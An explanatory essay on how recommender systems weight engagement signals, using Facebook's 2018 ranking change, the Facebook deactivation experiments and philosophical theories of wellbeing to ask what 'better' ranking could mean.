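# Can "better" behaviour be defined for a recommendation algorithm?

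## How a ranking objective steers people, and what has to be defined

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts on Facebook, videos on YouTube, songs on Spotify or products in an online shop. Such systems date from the mid-1990s. *Beyond Engagement*, the non-profit Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop, describes how GroupLens, one of the earliest, helped readers cope with the volume of posts on Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum. Readers rated posts with a single keystroke, and GroupLens used the ratings of similar people to predict what each reader would rate highly. But few people will rate everything they read or watch, so designers turned to what users did anyway, such as the headlines they clicked and the products they bought.

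A reader who gives an article four stars has rated it, but when a reader only clicks on it, somebody has to decide what the click counts for. Today's systems record many such actions, including clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent, which the industry calls engagement. Many people now propose that recommenders should make users or society better off instead of drawing as much engagement as possible. To build such a recommender, an engineer needs a definition of "better" that a computer can use to decide which of two posts to rank higher.

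### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

Most large recommenders share a basic design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, set out in simplified form. Moderation first removes whatever breaks the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter cuts the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. The system multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

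score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The algorithm sorts the candidates by score and often reorders the top of the list so that no single topic or source fills it.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 5% and 3%. A like has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 30 | Score if a comment weighs 5 |
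|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 5% | 3% | 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 | 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 |

Post B ranks first if a comment is worth 30 points, and post A ranks first if it is worth 5. They tie at 7.5. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in each case, so the change in order comes entirely from how much somebody decided a comment should count.

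Real formulas are longer. X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's AI-assisted reading of a later version, counts about sixty predictions for each post. In that reading, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post minus 234. Such figures go out of date quickly because platforms change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes about an earlier release.

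A weight may be large partly because the action it applies to is rare. Users report far less often than they like, so without a big multiplier the tiny probability of a report would have almost no effect on the score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds this explanation in the code itself. A weight of 30 on comments therefore does not mean that one comment does a person thirty times as much good as one like. How much comments should influence the feed overall is still a value judgement, because behavioural data show how likely a comment is but cannot show whether it is worth having.

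### Objective, proxy and target

The objective is the number that engineers build the recommender to maximize; in the example, it is the score. The target is the outcome they hope this will bring about, such as users being better off. Since no computer can measure that directly, they pick a proxy, a measurable stand-in like watch time or the answer to a survey question. Anyone who calls the result better or worse is applying a standard, a set of values for judging outcomes.

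In early news recommenders, the target was articles of value to the reader, the proxy was the click, and the objective was predicted clicks. Publishers responded with clickbait, which, as Partnership on AI puts it, "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks."

A proxy can be fairly accurate while a company only monitors it, but become much less accurate once the company optimises for it. This is Goodhart's law, which Stray and colleagues illustrate with school tests. When scores decide who advances, teachers teach to the test and the scores no longer measure what they did. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people *think* correlates with value to users, the platform or others, which leaves open whether it actually does.

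### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook tried to give its feed a better target. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, changed the goal he set for product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for wellbeing than contact with other people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the system would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. He wrote that posts that goaded people into commenting would not count as meaningful.

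The company had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave, according to leaked internal documents cited in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal.

Facebook's proxy was a points total. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji, reshare without text or reply to an invitation earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Multipliers adjusted these points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Hagey and Horwitz present the points as the internal measure of the change's success, and do not say that the ranking formula used exactly the same numbers. Merrill and Oremus (2021) describe the formula itself in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post report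 based on the same documents. They write that from 2017 the ranking algorithm counted an emoji reaction as five likes and a reply as up to 30.

The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones. But many users said their feeds had got worse when Facebook's data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018. Other memos reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new ranking favoured. Apart from the multipliers, the ranking scores a quarrel between strangers as highly as a conversation. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of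 one of his site's posts, a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

The "angry" reaction became the best-known detail. Merrill and Oremus report that in 2019 company researchers found it was much more common on civic and health misinformation and on low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020, then set "angry" to zero in September 2020. Reason (2021) objected that the press had left out "love", which carried the same bonus and was clicked about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week against 429 million). This is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook singled out anger for reward, but the researchers' finding still matters because a modest number of extra points can do harm if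 they go mostly to the worst posts.

After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists saw less misinformation and graphic violence in users' feeds, and no loss of activity. This is the closest thing to a test of a single weight in the leaked documents, but it didn't isolate that weight, because Facebook changed other signals in the same round. These included the weight of one-character comments, which had counted 15 times as much as a like.

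Next TV's *Facebook Calls '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Piece 'Misleading'* printed Facebook's reply. Facebook said that the change aimed to prompt conversations between family and friends, that research shows these are better for wellbeing, and that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The history is right, but it answers a larger accusation than the memos made. The memos described what the ranking promoted in the feed, and that finding can be important even if Facebook isn't to blame for American politics.

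### One formula, many people

A newspaper editor who favours provocative stories affects only that paper's readers. Facebook's News Feed served nearly three billion people when Hagey and Horwitz wrote, and the same scoring system sorted posts in more than 100 languages. Even when a change to the system's weights makes only a slight difference to one person's evening, it alters the mix of posts a whole country sees, on the same day for everybody.

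People who post then notice which posts do well. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform." Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks drew the most engagement. These sources had lost reach and had reason to fault Facebook, and the Polish figure is self-reported. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the period begins with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could account for much of the rise. The complaints are consistent, though, and Facebook researchers heard similar ones from parties in Taiwan and India.

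Facebook used weights to change what people did, setting them very high for features it wanted users to take up. Merrill and Oremus report that a live video could weigh up to 600 times as much as other posts. According to an internal document, this caused several low-quality videos to spread very rapidly.

The position paper *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which people's behaviour produces the data that train the algorithm, the algorithm decides what people see, and what they see shapes their behaviour. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, listed with the most downloaded first. A few songs got far more downloads than the rest, but which songs these were varied between identical set-ups, and a separate measure of quality predicted success poorly. The download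 counts reflected a song's position in the list as well as how much people liked it.

MusicLab did not personalise anything, and it is uncertain how strong the loop is in a modern feed. Stray and colleagues note that engagement ranking often drives users into ever narrower selections in simulations, whereas studies of real news personalisation find selections about as diverse as those of human editors. Still, when a company treats users' behaviour as evidence of what they want, that behaviour is partly the effect of the company's own earlier choices, some of which may have changed what users want.

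### How companies build a value into a ranker

Facebook's attempt was similar to attempts elsewhere. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, compared cases from Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and others, and found the same three steps. Designers notice a bad outcome and name a concept for it, such as clickbait. They operationalise the concept, which means defining a procedure for detecting it, usually a model trained on examples labelled by people. Then they adjust the ranking to show users more or less of it.

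The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues describes an imaginary news service that wants to make its readers more tolerant of other political views. Its designers suppose that more varied articles will help, though the evidence for that is mixed. They ask human raters whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, train a model to predict the raters' answers, and add the prediction to the ranking. They then test the new ranking on a small group of users. If engagement drops, teams inside the company negotiate over whether the gain in diversity justifies the loss. If the company keeps the change, it sets a "guardrail", a limit on how much any later change may reduce diversity. Because the model predicts raters' opinions of articles rather than measuring readers' tolerance, the last step is to keep checking whether readers have become more tolerant.

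Adjustments can also fail because of simple arithmetic. When Facebook's models classified a post as bad, Facebook halved its score to demote it. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit, and Merrill and Oremus report that a few reached a billion. A post with that score would stay at the top of the feed even after the score was halved.

Stray and colleagues make a more basic criticism of the whole procedure in the 2021 paper. They argue that companies take up problems one at a time, often after they have spread, and address only those that designers can see. This favours the designers' social circles and moral opinions, and Stray and colleagues consider the second bias worse.

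### The standard that applies by default

A company that leaves "better" undefined to avoid imposing anyone's values still has to put its feed in some order, and any order favours some posts over others. Even a plain chronological list favours people who post often. In practice the default is to rank by engagement, for the understandable reason Partnership on AI gives, which is that nobody uses a system that produces none. A list of harms to avoid does not settle the order either. Stray and colleagues point out that a rule against promoting false news gives a recommender no guidance on which true news to show.

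In 2019, some Facebook staff proposed giving the emoji reactions different weights, and the company declined. One employee wrote afterwards that "the voice of caution won out" by "not trying to distinguish different reaction types". But keeping the weights equal was also a ranking decision, and it gave a post that infuriated people the same bonus as one they loved.

A proxy can also become the standard by which changes are judged. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests on civic and health posts had shown that this reduced false content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea more widely but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI is the company's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions). Facebook had introduced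 this metric as a proxy for people's wellbeing, and two years later it required that proposals to make the feed less harmful not lower the metric.

Anyone who proposes a different standard has to specify what should improve. Facebook named wellbeing and close ties, while many of the memos against the change were about misinformation and political hostility, which people can see a lot of without feeling worse. The definition must also specify which evidence counts, because in 2018 comment counts and user surveys pointed in opposite directions. It must specify who judges, too. Fortune's *Facebook's New Feed and the News* (2018) observed that Facebook would, as usual, decide what "meaningful" meant. Finally, it must specify for whom the feed should be better when people disagree, as they did about this change from the start. Republican officials met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain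 about the new ranking. Inside the company, some staff wanted to suppress angry posts, while another argued that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on them.

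## Saying what is supposed to get better: behaviour, wellbeing or society

A recommender might be meant to improve users' behaviour, their wellbeing or society. The argument over Facebook's 2018 change mixed these up. Facebook's points system counted behaviour, the stated aim was wellbeing, and the critical memos were mostly about harm to society. A recommender can improve one of these while making another worse, so anyone defining "better" has to specify which one they mean.

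### What users do

Behaviour is the easiest of the three to record. A company can find out within a day whether people are scrolling less or insulting each other less. But the same hour online can relieve one person's loneliness and deprive another of sleep, so less scrolling may not help everyone. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. If the target were less time on Facebook, the successes would include both a participant who reported being "way less stressed" and an introvert who spent a lot of time alone and "felt very cut off from people that I like."

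What people do instead of scrolling also matters. Participants in that experiment reported spending more time with friends and family, but also watching more television alone. Civility has a similar weakness as a target, because comment threads become politer both when people learn to disagree without insults and when the people being insulted stop posting. Less scrolling and more civil comments may be useful proxies, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes they should represent.

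### Three theories of wellbeing

In philosophy, a person's wellbeing is whatever is ultimately good for them, as opposed to things like money that are only useful for getting it. Parfit (1984) divided theories of wellbeing into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. This division is now standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry.

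Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one, usually understood as the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured pleasures by how intense they are and how long they last. A hedonist's recommender would predict how good each post will make a user feel and for how long, then subtract any bad feelings that follow, including those after the user puts the phone down. This differs from maximising engagement, because people often keep reading things that upset them.

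The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. Suppose a machine could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know they weren't real. Hedonism seems to imply that plugging in would be good for you. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake, because we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we had done them. A feed could raise the same problem. If a lonely user gets warm replies all evening from fake accounts and never finds out, a hedonist has to count that evening as just as good for her as one spent getting equally pleasant replies from friends.

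Hedonists can reply that this intuition is useful even if it is false. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who lose themselves in activities they value for their own sake. So if hedonism were true, we would still benefit from believing that real novels and real friends matter in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as the hedonist's strongest reply and warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the machine. The reply weakens the objection, but accepting it means distrusting a judgement that many people hold firmly.

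According to desire theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. This avoids the experience machine objection, because the would-be novelist wants to write a novel, and she doesn't write one on the machine. Economists made these theories popular because they found pleasure hard to measure and harder to compare between people. They turned instead to the preferences that people's choices reveal, often measured in money. Ranking by clicks follows similar reasoning. A recommender based on a desire theory would fulfil as many of a user's desires as possible, giving more weight to the strong ones.

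Parfit objects by imagining a drug that is free, never runs out and gives no pleasure. Anyone who takes it will want it badly every morning and will suffer without it. If every fulfilled desire makes a life better, you have a reason to start taking the drug, because you would then fulfil a strong desire every day. A recommender built on this version of the theory could raise its score by making people crave the feed and then satisfying the craving.

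Desire theorists can answer by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole. Somebody who would rather not be an addict is then worse off as one, however many cravings she satisfies. But people can also form desires about their whole lives in ignorance. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan brought up in a monastery who chooses to stay a monk because he doesn't know what life as a cook or gardener would be like. Desire theorists can therefore count only the desires a person would have with full information, though a recommender has no record of those. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her. Others think the theory gets the order of explanation wrong, since we want to write a novel because it is worth writing, and our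 desire isn't what makes it worthwhile.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them. Friendship and knowledge are commonly listed as goods. A recommender based on such a list would predict how much each post adds to each good, and would need weights to trade one good against another. Zuckerberg justified Facebook's 2018 goal, contact with friends and family, by citing research that linked such contact to wellbeing, though the goal itself looks like a list with one entry. If contact is good only because it makes people happier, evidence that it doesn't would be a reason to drop the goal. Facebook could keep the goal despite that evidence if friendship is part of a good life in itself.

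Critics call objective lists élitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory, in which friendship or knowledge benefits only people who want or enjoy it. Others add autonomy to the list. Others accept the charge but argue that a theory can be élitist and true, and that believing opera is good for people doesn't give anyone the right to make them watch it. This last reply works better for a philosopher than for a recommender company, because a company that ranks content by its list is already acting on it and so has to face the question of paternalism.

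### One evening, two feeds

Suppose a woman called Ana has a free hour before bed. One version of her feed is full of comedy clips, and the other is mostly posts and messages from friends.

| | Comedy clips | Friends' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average enjoyment during the hour, out of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Minutes she regrets the next morning | 40 | 10 |
| Minutes in contact with friends | 5 | 25 |

For a hedonist, regret matters only as far as it feels bad. If each regretted minute takes 0.05 points off Ana's mood, the clips score 8 − 2 = 6 and the friends' posts score 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the clips are better. If each regretted minute takes off more than 0.1 points, the friends' posts are better.

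A desire theorist who prioritises Ana's considered desires would count the minutes she still endorses the next morning, which favours the friends' posts by 50 minutes to 20. A desire theorist who counts only her momentary desires may well prefer the clips, since Ana kept wanting another. An objective list theorist with friendship on the list chooses the friends' posts, with 25 minutes against 5 for the clips.

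The desire theorist and the list theorist agree here because Ana wanted to hear from her friends. Suppose instead that she had been with people all day and wanted to be left alone, and so regrets 40 minutes of the friends' posts and only 10 minutes of the clips. The desire theorist now chooses the clips. The list theorist still chooses the friends' posts, unless the theory is a hybrid and Ana got nothing from the contact.

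The table also leaves out the possibility that Ana would have been better off going to sleep. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into a recommender for places to go. It defines a user's net benefit as the enjoyment of an outing minus the cost of getting there. Under one rule, the system recommends an outing only if the net benefit is likely enough to be zero or more. Under another, it recommends the outing only if the user is unlikely to lose much compared with their best alternative. If no outing qualifies, the system can recommend nothing.

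Suppose someone values a restaurant across town at 10 and the trip there at −7, and a nearby café at 6 and the trip there at −1. The restaurant passes the no-harm test with a net benefit of 3. But the café's net benefit is 5, so the restaurant fails the regret test unless the system tolerates a loss of 2. Uğurel and Yabe tried their rules on simulated travellers, whose benefits they could specify, but somebody has to measure the benefits for real people.

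### Paying people to leave Facebook

The 2018 experiment by Allcott and colleagues shows how hard that is. They recruited American users through advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject, and asked each of 2,743 people for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, ending just after the midterm elections. A computer had already generated an offer. If the offer was above a person's price, they were paid the amount offered and had to deactivate their account. If it was below, they kept their account and got no payment for leaving. People had a reason to answer honestly, because overstating their price could only lose them an offer they would have been glad to accept.

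Almost everyone was offered either $102 or nothing, chosen at random. Among people willing to leave Facebook for less than $102, this created a group of 580 who were due to leave and a comparison group of 1,081 who carried on as usual. The researchers checked public profiles and found the first group's accounts inactive 90% of the time. The comparison excludes the 39% of users who wanted $102 or more, so the results come from people who valued Facebook less than average.

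Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. After four weeks, an index of happiness, life satisfaction, loneliness, anxiety and depression showed wellbeing 0.09 standard deviations higher among those who left than among those who stayed. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) On the happiness questions, the gain was 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Allcott and colleagues estimated that the overall effect was 25 to 40% as large as that of psychological interventions such as individual therapy and self-help. People who had started out less happy, or with less of a social life offline, tended to gain more.

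The prices seem to contradict the evidence that Facebook made people slightly less happy. In a sample weighted to resemble American Facebook users, the median price for four weeks away from Facebook was $100 and the average was $180. Economists normally treat such a price as the value a product has for its user. Multiplying the average by 172 million American users gives a value of $31 billion for four weeks of Facebook.

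| Measure | Result | Better off without Facebook? |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing over the past four weeks, from a survey | Rose by 0.09 standard deviations | Yes, slightly |
| Mood and loneliness, from daily text messages | No clear change | Unclear |
| Participants' own verdict on leaving | About 80% said it was good for them | Yes |
| Payment required to leave | Median of $100 | No |
| News knowledge | Fell by 0.19 standard deviations | No |
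| Time with friends and family | Rose by 0.16 standard deviations | Yes |

Which rows matter most depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist has reason to trust the text messages most, because they recorded feelings as they happened, but those results were inconclusive. A desire theorist can cite the price, or the 80% who were glad to have left. Someone who counts both friendship and knowledge as parts of wellbeing has to weigh a gain in friendship against a loss of knowledge. The loss of knowledge was small in practical terms. The comparison group averaged 7.26 on a ten-question news quiz, and leaving lowered the score by 0.14.

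People may overrate Facebook until they try living without it, which would reconcile the survey with the prices. Allcott and colleagues tested this by asking again, after the four weeks, how much people would need to be paid to stay away for another four. Those who had left lowered their price by up to 14% relative to the comparison group. So people seem to have overrated Facebook somewhat, but it kept most of its value to them after a month away.

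The prices are not very firm either. After people learned of the $102 offer, they asked for much more to extend their absence than they had asked for the first four weeks, perhaps because the figure suggested what to charge. They also named their prices on the assumption that everybody else would stay on Facebook, and those prices could be very different if their friends left too. Allcott and colleagues do not settle whether the surveys or the prices better measure welfare, and their data give no obvious reason to ignore either.

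### A larger experiment, with smaller effects

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much bigger study, run in partnership with Facebook's parent company, Meta, before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to do so for one week. Both groups then reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

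Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. Averaged over the three questions and both platforms, this is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is statistically significant, but the Instagram result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, once they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The largest Instagram effect, 0.111 standard deviations, was among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirming.

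When posts on X called the findings shocking, the magazine Reason objected that the study had found little evidence of harm and pointed out that eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta. The effects are small, and smaller than most earlier experiments had found. But the estimates for both platforms are in the same direction as the 2018 result, which makes it hard to believe that Facebook was improving the average participant's mood. It is fair to mention Meta's involvement, though the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. A bigger limitation is that fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part.

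The 2025 paper also has better data on what people did instead. Participants in 2018 described how they had spent their time, but in 2020 some let the researchers track their phones. About three-quarters of the time they saved on Facebook went to other apps, as did essentially all of the time saved on Instagram. The study therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with apps like TikTok and YouTube, and is weaker evidence of how people would feel if they spent the time offline.

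Neither experiment isolates the recommender's effect, because people who deactivate Facebook lose its groups, event invitations and birthday greetings along with the ranked feed. A company has to test a different ranking to find out how much it would help.

### What a wellbeing survey captures and misses

Surveys can measure things that records of behaviour don't contain, such as how anxious users feel or how satisfied they are with their lives. Surveys linked to an experiment can also correct mistakes that come from looking at usage alone. Before the 2018 experiment began, heavier Facebook users reported lower wellbeing, and this association was about three times as large as the effect of leaving Facebook. This may be partly because lonely or depressed people turn to Facebook more. A company that relied on the association would overestimate the harm its feed does.

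The study by Allcott and colleagues also casts some doubt on the research that Zuckerberg cited against passive viewing. They found no difference between active and passive users in how much leaving Facebook improved wellbeing. Their sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference, and they did not randomly assign people to use Facebook actively or passively. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that more commenting makes Facebook better for its users.

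Surveys also depend on memory and on the choice of questions. In a 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook later recalled a better month, but their answers to daily text messages showed no clear improvement. A month after the experiment, they reported using Facebook's mobile app 23% less than the comparison group. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the drop was only 8% and could have been chance. People may also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Allcott and colleagues checked whether participants who suspected the researchers of an anti-Facebook agenda gave different results, and found that they did not.

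On some theories, even accurate answers cover only part of wellbeing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers who study happiness assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it. Measuring contentment is enough only if wellbeing consists of contentment. The man who stayed a monk because he knew nothing else might give his life the highest rating. Some psychologists therefore use broader measures. Martin Seligman, for instance, includes relationships, meaning and accomplishment as well as positive emotion, but a company that adds these has started writing an objective list of what makes a life go well.

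Wellbeing surveys are also poorly suited to choosing between posts. An answer about the past four weeks reflects a person's job, health and family as well as thousands of posts, and it doesn't show which posts helped. Giving up Facebook entirely moved the index by 0.09 standard deviations, so reordering the feed would probably move it much less. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people, or roughly 166,000 instead of 1,661. Stray and colleagues list long-term wellbeing as a major open problem for recommenders, partly because worthwhile effects may take months or years to appear.

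### Why users' wellbeing does not settle what is good for society

What a person reads also affects people who never see the feed. A voter who avoids the news may have a calmer month, but her vote still affects everyone else. In 2018, leaving Facebook cut the time people spent on news by 15%, and they did not make up for it elsewhere. A recommender optimised only for its users' mood would hide political news if that news lowered their mood. Other studies provide some evidence that it does, although in the 2020 experiment people who were more involved in politics did not gain significantly more from leaving.

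Recommendations that are good for each user can also have a different effect on society as a whole. Uğurel and Yabe cite a simulation in which recommendations led individuals to visit a wider range of places, but visits overall became more concentrated on places that were already popular, leaving less popular places with a smaller share.

Philosophers who accept welfarism, the view that wellbeing is all that ultimately matters, can deal with these cases by counting everybody's wellbeing instead of only the user's, but they still have to decide how to weigh one person's wellbeing against another's. Utilitarians want the largest total. Egalitarians object that a slightly better evening for a million users might not justify making life miserable for one person they harass, and others would say that person has a right not to suffer it. Some of these critics see their objections as claims about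 wellbeing too, because they concern giving priority to the worst off or protecting people from suffering. So people can agree that only wellbeing matters and still disagree about which society is better.

A company could try to avoid the problem by targeting a specific social outcome, such as lower polarisation. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced an index of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations. The gap between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's opinions on policy shrank by about 8%. Affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, did not clearly change. People who left also knew less about the news, so anyone who calls the result an improvement for democracy has to judge whether the small increase in agreement outweighs the loss of knowledge.

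The effect may also depend on the country. Americans who left Facebook moved slightly closer together on policy. But Stray and colleagues describe an attempt to repeat the experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where two weeks away from social media increased affective polarisation between ethnic groups. The result depended on how ethnically mixed people's offline social circles were, which suggests that social media had been giving some users contact with other groups that they lacked elsewhere.

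## Reading what people want from what they do and what they say

In the 2018 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people asked for a lot of money to leave Facebook, but most of those who left said afterwards that leaving had been good for them. For every post, the designers of a recommender can infer what a person wants from what they do (a revealed preference) or ask them (a stated preference). The two often conflict, as they did in the experiment, so designers have to decide which to believe, and when.

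### The case for watching what people do

Data on behaviour is plentiful, while only a small fraction of users ever answer a question about a post. Acting on a preference also takes more time than stating one. A man who says he wants documentaries but watches comedy every night may be describing the person he would like to be, and a feed full of documentaries would probably bore him.

Companies also value engagement as a means of getting people to come back, which they care about more. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) gives this as the reason platforms rank by engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) agrees, drawing on a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms and on published and leaked evidence. Several of those platforms keep a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years,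 and these users spend much less time on the platform and return less often. When Facebook and Instagram tried such feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

These comparisons show that people come back more often to feeds ranked mainly by engagement. Coming back is better evidence of a considered want than clicking, because a person usually decides to open an app before anything in it has caught her attention. But the comparisons don't isolate the effect of engagement, because the normal feeds also used other ranking factors, such as penalties for low-quality posts.

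Some actions are better evidence of what people want than others. People at the workshop had found that longer and more deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tended to matter more for long-term retention. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose. Watch time is also imperfect evidence, because people can keep watching after they have stopped wanting to.

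### Potato chips and the two-system model

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all the chips without noticing. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

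When people watch on impulse, engagement can rise while the value they get falls. Suppose that after each video, a user has a 50% chance of watching the next one on impulse. Otherwise she stops to think, and then has a 20% chance of quitting. Her overall chance of quitting after each video is therefore 10%, and her sessions average 10 videos. The company then finds videos that raise the chance of her continuing on impulse to 80%. Her chance of quitting after each video falls to 4%, so her sessions average 25 videos. If the net value of a video to her has also dropped from 1 to 0.3, engagement has risen by 150% while the average total value of a session has fallen from 10 to 7.5.

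That example simply assumes that the value per video drops. The model in the paper, which has a slightly different rule for when people stop, explains why it would. It divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and describes the content with three quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
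- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A fourth quantity, W, is what the user could have gained by spending the time on something else.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested and gains v̄ − W from each item on average. This phase lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs her W and gives her nothing. The expected session length T and the expected value S are therefore:

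E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = max( (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), 0 )

The zero is there because system 2 also decides whether to open the app. If it expects to lose from a visit, the user stays away, and E[T] is then zero too. With v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Average items per session, E[T] | Value to the user, E[S] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
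| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

An engineer who sees only the middle column would think things were going very well until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if only p changes, engagement is highest at the level of moreishness where the user gets nothing out of visiting. They compare this to people who use a platform heavily and then announce that they are deleting their account.

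The model assumes that the company wants to make its users as well off as possible but can observe only session length, so the result doesn't depend on greed. If p is zero, longer sessions can mean happier users, and the company does well by maximising engagement. If p isn't zero, a session may be long because the content is good or because it is hard to put down, and the company can't tell which from session length alone.

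More moreish content may also be better for people. Suppose that in the same example v̄ rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The value of a session then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 when p reaches 0.55, and falls after that. A company maximising engagement would raise p to about 0.9, where sessions average more than 14 items and their value to the user has fallen to zero.

Engagement can also mislead without any impulse. A long series of instructional videos keeps a user watching for longer than one short video that answers her question, although each part is worth less to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, when the most engaging content is not the most valuable, either it is more moreish than the most valuable content, or each item is worth less but the content holds system 2's interest for longer. If no content is very moreish and all of it is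 about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available.

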